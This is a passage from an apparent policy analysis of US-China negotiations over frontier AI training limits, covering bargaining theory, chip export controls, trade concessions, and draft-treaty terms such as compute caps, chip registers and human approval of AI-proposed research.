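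In one procedure they discuss, the buyer and seller name prices at the same moment and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20, then in equilibrium the seller asks for two-thirds of her valuation plus 5, and the buyer bids two-thirds of his plus about 1.7. A seller with a valuation of 10 therefore asks for 11.7, while a buyer with a valuation of 14 bids 11, so they don't trade, even though a price of 12 would have left both better off. Trade happens only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 5. No other procedure achieves a larger average gain, yet about 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. About 84% of the possible gain survives because the failed deals are the ones with the least to gain.

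The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows a bargain exists. In the example with two kinds of rival, the seller never needs more than 10 and the buyer always gains 20, so both would always accept a fixed price of 12. If a third country could get them to accept such a price without haggling, neither would have a reason to misstate its beliefs. A fixed price is a reasonable fallback even when the two sides' possible valuations overlap. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that it can achieve at least half of the possible gains if the buyer's median valuation is above the seller's.

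American and Chinese valuations probably do overlap, since an American government that felt sure of winning would offer almost nothing for Chinese restraint. But the theorem also assumes that each party values an extra dollar the same whatever else happens. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) finds that efficient trade is often possible without that assumption. Chips, for instance, would be worth much more to a state if AI turned out to be decisive.

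### What could make a statement credible

In Fearon's account, an act is informative if a bluffing state would be unwilling to take it. Suppose the two states settle halfway between their reservation prices. A rival that the buyer knows to be doubtful gets 11, and one it knows to be half-convinced gets 15, so a doubter gains 4 by passing for half-convinced. Only an act that would cost a doubter more than 4 can prove that a rival is half-convinced. Building an enormous training cluster might cost enough, but it would also give the rival what the buyer was paying it not to have. Fearon makes a similar point about troop movements, which can prove a state's resolve but also make war more likely.

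Proving doubt takes the opposite kind of action, one that a doubter could easily take and a believer would hate to take. China has done several things that seem to fit, though none is clear proof. After Baidu showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, the company had to wait months for the regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence, whereas a government desperate to reach AGI first would presumably have hurried. But the licence concerned the public release of a product, not the training of the next model. China also lets companies publish their models, but companies do this partly to win users. It has left its AI chips scattered among small clusters, but the believer in ChinaTalk's debate thinks that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if American export controls did not keep chips from them.

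The buyer also has to prove that it would show restraint if it won, because part of the price reflects the seller's fear of what a victorious rival would do to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reverses Fearon's problem by considering a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage. That state wants its rival to believe it would respect the rival's sovereignty, but only the state itself knows whether it would. A half-convinced seller that believed the buyer's assurance might put its loss from a rival's victory at 20 instead of 100, which would lower its price from 10 to 6. Every buyer will therefore claim that it would show restraint, even if it would not.

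A statement can be credible without any action to back it up if a lie would also be believed by people whose belief would hurt the speaker. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) consider a company that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither should trust what the company tells it privately. When the company addresses both at once, a lie that helps it with one would hurt it with the other, so it may tell the truth. Similarly, if Beijing exaggerated its belief in AGI in an order to its own ministries, it might gain 4 from the Americans, but officials would move chips from factories to clusters that Beijing thought useless. If that waste came to more than 4, the Americans could believe the order.

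Another test is to compare what a government tells different audiences. In February 2025 Gao Wen, who heads a major state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that AI was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". Gao sounds more convinced than Ding did. But Gao is a scientist, and Ding, a vice premier, may know less about AI, so the difference doesn't show that Beijing tells foreigners one thing and domestic audiences another.

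A second audience can also prevent honest communication. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, they might do nothing but posture. *Lobbying with two audiences* compares their result with the case where a speaker can prove its claims. It finds that such a speaker may reveal everything in private but not in public, and never the reverse. So American test results that Chinese experts could check would be better shared in private, while an unsupported claim about what a government expects is more believable in a document that its own officials must follow.

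A buyer can also learn what the seller believes by offering two contracts and seeing which it picks. The seller could accept 6 to stop entirely, or 5 for a half measure that preserves the right to catch up described earlier. The half measure halves both the seller's loss and the buyer's gain.

| | Full stop, for 6 | Half measure, for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful rival's gain | 4 | 4 |
| Half-convinced rival's gain | −4 | 0 |
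| Buyer's gain | 14 | 5 |

The half-convinced rival takes the half measure. The doubtful rival is indifferent between the two contracts when stopping entirely pays 6, so it would stop for slightly more. That is three times its reservation price, but if the buyer offered less, the doubter would do better by pretending to be half-convinced. If the buyer puts the chance of doubt at 60%, it expects to gain 10.4 from the pair of contracts, 10.8 from a single offer of 2, and 10 from a single offer of 10. Compared with offering 2, the buyer gains slightly less on average with the pair but always gets some agreement.

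One drawback is that a rival that chose the full stop would reveal its doubt, and could expect a lower offer when the deal came up for renewal. Another is that a state that meant to take the money and train in secret would also choose the full stop, so we can infer a state's beliefs from its choice only if it intends to comply.

### What an offer teaches

The buyer's offer also reveals something about the buyer's own estimate, so a generous offer can lead the doubtful state not to sell. Suppose the doubtful state guesses that an offer of 11 splits the difference between 2 and the buyer's valuation. It can then infer a valuation of 20, which in the model implies that the buyer puts the chance of a decisive prize at 0.5. If the doubtful state moves its own estimate halfway towards that, from 0.05 to 0.275, its price rises to 11, the same as the offer. If it gives the American judgement any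 more weight than its own, it refuses. It would have learned almost nothing from an offer of 2.

A rejected offer can leave the convinced state worse off than making no offer. If the rival became more worried about AGI, raced harder and raised its own chance of winning from 20% to 30%, the convinced state would lose 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10. An accepted offer would gain it 9, so with these numbers it should make the offer only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is above 53%.

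So far Beijing has learned little from American requests for restraint, because it distrusts the people asking. When Amodei called for global pacing in September 2026, Chinese officials and state media treated the request as an attempt to contain China. The same day, a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Someone who thinks a warning about AI is a trick will not take it as evidence that AGI is near.

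A concession would be harder to dismiss than an essay. If Washington gave up something it clearly valued, Chinese officials would have good evidence that the Americans believed what they said. That would help negotiate a mutual halt, but it would also lead China to demand more in a one-sided deal.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military and coercive power to an insecure rival. He worries that overselling could provoke an attack, but the same advice would suit a state that wants its rival to accept limits without demanding much in return. He doubts that the American government could follow it, because companies and individuals seeking investment have every reason to talk AGI up and are much louder. Washington might still disguise its interest by making training limits one item in a large trade package, where it is unclear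 what was given in exchange for each concession, but Chinese negotiators would probably notice which item the Americans refused to drop.

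## What chips, export controls and trade concessions can buy

Any deal that tied training limits to other issues would draw on measures the two governments already use against each other. Washington decides which AI chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies may buy and, lately, how much computing power they may rent abroad. It also sets tariffs and keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Beijing controls exports of rare earths and other minerals that American factories need. It can also open or close its large market and encourage Chinese companies to place big orders.

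The two governments have linked such measures before. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, in retaliation for Biden's expanded chip controls. It suspended the ban after the Busan truce, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The ban was a serious threat because China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. China's export controls also helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

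### Where things stood in early December 2026

In December 2025 Trump agreed that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms that followed. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what went to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff. None of these terms limited the size of Chinese training runs, and Washington asked for no other restraint on AI in return for loosening its best-known control.

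Beijing then made the chips hard to import. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, but the companies had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. Their allowances were thought to be up to 100,000 chips each (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more.

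Nvidia has not said why it stopped. A lack of customers seems unlikely, since Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. But that comes to only $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong, a fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales, or there were fewer than reported.

Chinese companies also rent advanced chips in other countries, which was legal under American law as of May 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, and Tencent had signed a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Japan. Many of the South-East Asian contracts run for five to seven years. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced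 computing power would come from chips rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips.

In November the US Commerce Department moved to stop companies based in China from renting large amounts of advanced computing power. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give these companies more than the full power of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also restricts chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China.

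The trade truce was barely holding. The September summit extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026). On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), pointed out that exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military. The US government complains that China has not eased rare-earth supplies as it promised, according to Sky News Arabia.

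The next day Washington announced a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which could double if trade talks collapse, according to Martin in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. On 30 November Beijing announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots. But a Chinese airline had just agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, and that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

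### Paying for restraint with computing power

Chips seem to be the most natural thing for Washington to offer a country that wants to spread AI through its economy, because hospitals, factories and phone apps all need computing power to run AI models. But frontier training needs the same chips, so a state that accepted them in exchange for not training large models would have the means to train one.

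A shipment of chips large enough to matter to China's economy would contain far more than a company would need to breach a strict cap on computation. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At a third of that speed, 750 of them would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, in about six and a half weeks. If a Chinese company linked up a tenth of the chips waiting in Hong Kong, it could reach 170 times the cap in a hundred days.

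The bargaining model shows when the risk is worth taking. The convinced state valued its rival's restraint at 20. Letting the rival buy chips costs it nothing directly, because Chinese companies pay full price. This ignores the help that chips give a rival's army, which some Americans would consider a large loss. A tariff cut worth 11 to the rival is assumed to cost the convinced state 11. If the rival takes the chips and trains in secret, the chips raise its chance of winning, and the convinced state loses 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10 for every ten percentage points of increase.

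| Payment | If the rival complies | If the rival trains in secret | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that add 10 points to the rival's chance | +20 | −10 | 33% |
| Chips that add 30 points | +20 | −30 | 60% |
| Tariff cuts worth 11 | +9 | −11 | 55% |

Offering the rival a modest number of chips is better than offering tariff concessions, even though the rival might misuse the chips, because the convinced state gives up so little if the rival complies, but offering a large number is worse. The danger of misuse also depends on the rival's beliefs. A doubtful state would value 30 extra percentage points of chance at only 0.05 × 0.3 × 200 = 3, so it has little reason to divert the chips from its factories. If it became convinced, the same 30 points would be worth 30 to it, and the chips would already be in its data centres.

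### Payments that are harder to misuse

Washington could try to sell chips that are good at running models but poor at training them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a handful of chips can often answer a user's question. Chips with slow connections between them would therefore be more useful to hospitals than to frontier laboratories. But developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results, and generating those attempts mostly means running the model. Automated AI research would also consist largely of running many copies of an existing model. These chips would therefore help enforce a cap on the largest training runs, but not a ban on automated research.

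The November rule exempts computing used for commercial recommendations, such as those of online shops and social networks. An agreement could extend that exemption to medicine or manufacturing. Someone would then have to check what the computers were doing, since an H200 can be switched from recommending videos to training a language model.

Renting out computing power is easier to reverse than selling chips, because the chips stay in a third country and their owner can cut off the customer. Under the American rule, for example, even chips already installed abroad can need a new licence if the data centre starts using them to serve large Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Beijing might accept such an arrangement if it still wants Chinese companies to keep most of their H200s abroad, though it may want that only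 to protect Chinese chipmakers.

The difficulty is that Washington has just used its power to cut off customers. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan, if they are in one place, are more than twenty times the threshold. A Chinese company that signed a five-year lease in good faith may now lose it in February. This power would reassure an American negotiator but worry a Chinese one, who would want a promise that Washington would cut access only after a proven breach.

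If Washington delivered chips in yearly instalments in return for compliance, it could stop after a breach but could not take back those it had already delivered. Sending older chips would reduce this problem, because they become less useful for frontier training as newer ones appear but may run a factory's quality-control software for years. A deal could adapt the rule that caps H200 sales to China at half of American sales, raising the fraction for each year of compliance.

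Engineers could also build hardware into chips that reports how they are used, which could help detect cheating. Washington already makes Nvidia send China-bound H200s for testing in the United States, where inspectors could install or check such hardware. Beijing, which has held up even ordinary H200s in Hong Kong, would probably suspect that the hardware was meant for spying.

Tariff cuts and market access almost entirely avoid the problem, since lower duties on Chinese furniture do little to help anyone train a model. The two governments have already agreed on a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions, according to Ng. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chips, and that early results could build trust. But soya bean purchases would be a concession from China to the United States, so they would help if Beijing wanted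 a mutual halt more than Washington did.

The main weakness of tariff cuts is that they don't last. Washington announced its 20% tariff six days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the two governments have been extending their truce two months at a time. A limit on training would have to last for years. A doubtful state could insist on a short agreement, which its negotiator might want anyway, but then neither side would gain much.

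### Norris's three conditions

William Norris, a political economist at Texas A&M University, sets three conditions for economic pressure to work, which Andrade summarises in China Focus. The state applying the pressure must need the product less than its target does. The target must have no substitute at a similar price. And the demand must be proportionate, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up something it regards as vital to its survival. Andrade thinks American trade policy towards China met none of these conditions over the past decade.

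Norris's conditions for threats should also apply to offers such as a chips-for-restraint deal, because an offer to lift a control has value only if the control harms the state it targets.

For the best AI chips, the asymmetry holds for companies but may not hold for the Chinese government. Andrade notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States, which made broad controls on chips painful at home. Nvidia, by contrast, has dropped licensed sales to China from its forecasts, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the Chinese market, which he valued at $50 billion in 2025. Chinese AI companies evidently need Nvidia's chips, since they rent them abroad and buy smuggled ones. But the Chinese government would do the negotiating, and it has stopped its own companies from importing chips that Washington had approved.

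That makes H200s a weak offer at present. Beijing would probably want more, perhaps chipmaking machines or the newer Blackwell chips, which Trump has never approved for China. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking machines were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The machines would also be the riskiest concession, because China could use them to make chips for decades after the agreement ended.

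China also has leverage. American factories can't quickly replace Chinese gallium or graphite, so if Washington threatened to cut off chips over a suspected breach, Beijing could threaten to cut off minerals. This mutual dependence makes a package more stable while both governments want it, but it also makes it harder for either to punish the other for cheating.

China's own chips are a weak substitute, but American chips obtained by other routes are a much better one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s was smuggled into China through 2025, which would be about a third of all the country's computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because researchers have to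 infer most of the trade from court cases, news reports and customs records.

Every smuggled or rented chip reduces what Beijing would concede for a legal one, so a government that hoped to trade chips for restraint would first have to enforce its controls well. The new rule would help if officials enforce it, but they have had trouble even learning where Nvidia's chips go. Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 1 December 2026 he told a House committee that diversion was a "complex problem", as CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports.

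Whether the demand is proportionate depends on how soon Beijing expects AGI. If Chinese leaders think it is distant, a cap on the largest training runs would require them to give up little, so a proportionate demand would be easier to make than it was in the trade war. Andrade argues that the trade war failed partly because Washington was in effect asking China to accept American dominance in advanced technology, which no government in Beijing could do. Self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing has been a national goal in China since 2020, so an American negotiator would do better to leave China's chip industry out of the deal and seek limits only on how its companies use chips. But if Beijing came to believe that AGI was near, the same cap could become disproportionate.

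### How Chinese chips change the price

Huang has long argued that refusing to sell chips pushes China to build its own, and that selling them would make Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Amodei thinks sales would instead boost China's chip industry. Events in 2026 only partly support Huang. Washington allowed sales, but Beijing kept most of the chips out and urged its companies to use domestic ones. China's drive for self-sufficiency evidently doesn't depend on whether Washington allows sales in a given year, although the years of controls before 2026 probably strengthened it.

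The drive is going slowly. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, reports that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only about 1% to 2% as much advanced computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI puts the figure higher, at under 4% for 2026, but expects it to fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Feith and the Institute for Progress favour strict controls, and none of these estimates includes every Chinese chipmaker, but Feith's and Epoch AI's projections both show Huawei falling further behind.

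If they are right, American chips will become more valuable to China for a few years, and Washington can wait before offering them. If Chinese companies solve the memory problem sooner, the offer will be worth less. In the model, the doubtful state needed at least 2 in return for stopping, so chips alone would not be enough once access to them was worth less than 2 to it.

Chinese progress would also make Washington want the deal more. Suppose better domestic chips raised the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, and both sides knew it. The convinced state would then give up to 0.5 × 0.4 × 200 = 40 for the rival's restraint instead of 20, while the rival, still doubting AGI, would want only 0.05 × 0.4 × 200 = 4. The bargaining range would be twice as wide, but Washington would have to offer something other than chips. Chips are therefore most valuable as a concession while the rival's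 own chip industry is weak, which is also when the deal seems least urgent.

### Should the controls be for sale?

A good argument for trading export controls for concessions is that the controls limit how many chips China gets without revealing how many it has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the total but says they are reliable only to within a factor of ten, because nobody outside China knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent or smuggle. An agreement that required China to declare its large clusters in return for legal chip sales could give Washington information that no export rule has produced.

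Controls may also be worth less in future. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. If a court found that the department still lacked that authority, Washington would lose the rental control without getting a concession in return.

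Washington could trade concessions through its existing institutions. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, announced that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule. Bessent therefore already has a large say over one of the controls he could offer to relax for Beijing.

People who would never trade away the export controls think the controls are already limiting China's AI. Feith argues that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale, that the controls deny China scale, and that China's chips are falling further behind as a result. The controls require no trust and would work equally well if Beijing were lying about its views on AGI. On this view, selling chips for a promise would replace a physical obstacle with one that depends on China keeping its word.

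This position is strongest for someone whose main fear is that China will get ahead. Export controls slow only China, so they do nothing to prevent an accident in an American laboratory, and by preserving the American lead they may make Washington less willing to accept limits itself. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, whoever builds it, would give up much less by trading the controls away.

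Other critics say the controls have already spoiled any agreement. When the November rule appeared, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026)). The commerce ministry said the rule breached the two leaders' understandings. If Beijing thinks the controls should never have existed, it will feel that it owes little in exchange for lifting them. It may also expect Washington to impose a new control before each negotiation to have something to give up.

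The mineral truce suggests that this objection can be overcome. China banned gallium exports in retaliation, and Washington could have refused to treat the ban's suspension as a concession. Instead it accepted the suspension as part of a wider trade in which both sides eased measures they had imposed on each other. The Global Times article *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, as saying that the latest extension showed "continued goodwill". Governments that accept relief from each other's sanctions in a deal over minerals could do the same over chips, provided Washington could show that the controls would stay lifted as long as China kept to the limit.

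## Terms that would cost an applications-focused state little

How much Washington would have to offer Beijing depends on what it asks Beijing to stop. A state that wants AI in its factories and hospitals mostly needs to run models, which takes far less hardware than training them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) says that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train a frontier model, but that a cluster of a few can then run it. So an agreement could in principle halt frontier training without restricting industrial use.

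Scher and colleagues aimed for such terms in their 2025 draft treaty, which would let people keep using existing AI. But some of its clauses would affect factories, chip plants and how Chinese companies learn from American ones. Beijing might object to these even if it thought AGI would never arrive.

### A cap on training runs

Under the draft, developers could do any training run below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to report the run in advance, open their code and data to inspection, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

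How much such a cap would burden an applications-focused state depends on how high the cap is set. In the table, the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B come from Scher and colleagues, and the others come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI rates its estimates for GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4.5 as low-precision.

| Model | Country | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the draft's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
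| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | US | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Pangu Ultra | China | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 36 |
| GPT-4.5 | US | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64 |
| Grok-3 | US | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |

A cap of 10²⁴ would bind developers in both countries, including those who only want to sell a good chatbot. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. The draft would create a further problem for Beijing by letting people keep using those models. American companies would keep models trained with hundreds of times the permitted computation, and no Chinese company could legally train one on the same scale.

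A cap of 10²⁶ operations on training compute would constrain American developers first. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed that level. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI's researchers expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

It is harder to say when Chinese companies would reach 10²⁶. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, a developer starting from GLM-4-Plus would pass 10²⁶ in about nine months, and one starting from DeepSeek-V3 would take two and a half years. Both models date from 2024, so some Chinese developers may have passed it already. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained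 a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Even if each accelerator ran at a tenth of an H100's peak speed, a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ in about eight months.

The level of the cap therefore determines which country has to give something up. If both countries signed a cap of 10²⁶, American companies would have to stop at once, while most Chinese companies could continue for a year or more. Washington would give up its lead in return for a promise that Beijing did not yet have to act on, much as Moscow once offered to ban missile warheads that only the Americans had tested. A cap of 10²⁴ would be fairer to Washington but would require Beijing to give up models that its companies already sell.

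### Progress under a cap

Finke points out that even a cap below the size of companies' usual training runs would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A developer held to 10²⁴ FLOP could match a model like Grok-3 in about five and a half years at the slowest of these rates, or 18 months at the fastest.

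Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own.

This would benefit a state that cares about applications, since its products would keep improving under the cap. The convinced state would get a delay of unknown length. To make the delay last, negotiators would have to restrict research as well or keep lowering the cap. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body could lower it, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Finke imagines governments raising the limit in steps as they become confident that development is safe. A doubtful state would probably prefer Finke's version, because a falling cap would eventually ban models that had been ordinary commercial products a few years earlier.

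### Existing models and distillation

A treaty can't recall models whose weights are already public, but it can limit how much people improve them. Scher and colleagues propose banning more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, a tenth of the limit for a new one. Sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks to reach that limit, and a hospital adapting a published model to its own records would rarely need that much computation.

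The limit would stop more ambitious work. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by training V3 further, and rounded estimates of the two models' training compute differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit. Negotiators would also have to decide whether successive runs on one model count together, since otherwise a company could reach 10²⁴ FLOP through ten permitted runs.

The reporting rules would burden the applications-focused state more. They start at 10²² FLOP and also cover further training of existing models, so a carmaker that trained a model on its own designs for more than a week on sixteen H100s would have to show those designs to foreign inspectors. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but that might not reassure the carmaker. Raising the reporting threshold to 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models would spare most such companies, and the convinced state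 would lose little.

None of these limits would prevent distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore train on about 170 billion tokens of those answers before reaching 10²³ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation among the ways around compute thresholds.

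Distillation matters more to China than one would guess from its companies' training budgets. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with so little computing power have to use it more efficiently, and one way to do so is to train a model on the outputs of a richer rival's model.

Under a one-sided deal, in which Chinese companies stopped training large models and American ones did not, the Chinese companies could keep learning from each new American model, provided they could get access to it. Beijing would then give up less by agreeing, and Washington would gain less from the deal. Under a mutual halt, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models, but they would eventually have nothing new to copy. A state that considered only its own training runs would therefore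 underestimate how much progress it would lose in a mutual halt.

### Open release and tests

Chinese companies that depend on publishing their models would also want to know what they could still publish. The draft restricts methods more than models. Developers such as DeepSeek usually describe their methods when they release a model, and the draft would bar them from publishing new ways of making general-purpose AI much more capable. They could keep giving away small models, but other developers would learn less from these releases.

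A narrower rule would forbid the release of weights only if tests showed that a model could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could. Barnett considers the release of such a model almost impossible to reverse. The best open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and small unregistered clusters could run them. The rule would protect the convinced state from such releases, and the doubtful state would give up nothing until its own companies' best models began to fail the tests.

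Tests before release would generally be a small burden, because both governments already control the release of some models. Beijing licenses public chatbots, and in 2026 Washington used export controls to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body test any model that companies trained within the limits, and use the results to adjust those limits.

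But a test before release comes too late to prevent dangerous training. A company could use an untested model internally for months, including to design the next one. If a test then showed the model was dangerous, the company could delete it, but Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

### Limits on research, by people and by machines

Algorithms could keep improving under a cap, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on methods for training a model across scattered clusters. They would encourage research on applications such as medical diagnosis, new materials and robots for specific tasks.

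The draft would also restrict the design of better AI chips and advances in making them, because efficient chips use less electricity and so make a secret data centre easier to hide. This would probably be the most damaging clause for Beijing, since Huawei's chips are far behind Nvidia's and the clause would keep them there. Even a government that thought AGI was a fantasy would refuse, because it wants its own chips for reasons unrelated to AGI. Negotiators could classify chip research as controlled, which means inspectors only monitor it, rather than prohibited, but secret data centres would then become easier to hide over time.

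Restricting ideas is harder than restricting large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. No inspector could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more computing power to find out which are worth using.

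A cap on single training runs does not cover much of this testing either, because each experiment can stay below it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws partly on the financial accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), finds that companies spend most of their research compute on other work, including experiments.

Automated AI research would also fall mostly outside the cap, because it consists largely of running existing models. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they did not think existing models could advance AI research much, so they left people free to run them. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. A treaty that left such systems unsupervised could then fail to achieve its purpose.

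A complete ban on using AI for software or research would be very expensive for an applications-focused state. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, says that AI writes most of its new code, and other Chinese companies sell coding tools. A narrower rule could let AI write software but require a person to approve any large training experiment that an AI system proposes, and to approve any new training method before a developer uses it. Such a rule would resemble what Xi asked for in Washington, when he said AI development should always stay under human control.

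A rule requiring people to approve AI systems' research proposals would slow the loop in which AI improves AI to the speed at which people can read them. It would slow American laboratories more than Chinese ones if the American ones are closer to automating their research. It would still affect China, where the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute says it already uses AI to find new neural network designs. A tired or compliant employee could undermine the rule by approving everything.

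### Registers that reach the factory floor

Inspectors can't enforce a cap unless they know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would require governments to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and to house it in a declared facility. The register would list each chip's type, serial number and location. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving a chip.

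This would be a large burden on a country with many robots. The draft counts chips in the same place as one cluster, and it includes many kinds of specialised AI processors. A plant with 200 robots, each carrying a chip a tenth as powerful as an H100, would hold the equivalent of 20 H100s. Read literally, the draft would require the plant to declare itself to an international body and ask permission to send a robot to another plant. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators would have to define "AI chip" more precisely, and an exemption for chips inside machines would remove the worst of the burden. Small clusters in offices and universities would still have to register or move to a shared data centre.

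The registration threshold is so low because the compute cap is so low. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a cap at that level requires inspectors to track much smaller groups of chips. The same thousand chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so with a cap at that level, a register could start at about 1,000 chips and leave out nearly every factory and hospital. Washington's November rule on renting chips abroad already sets a threshold close to that, at 750 H200s.

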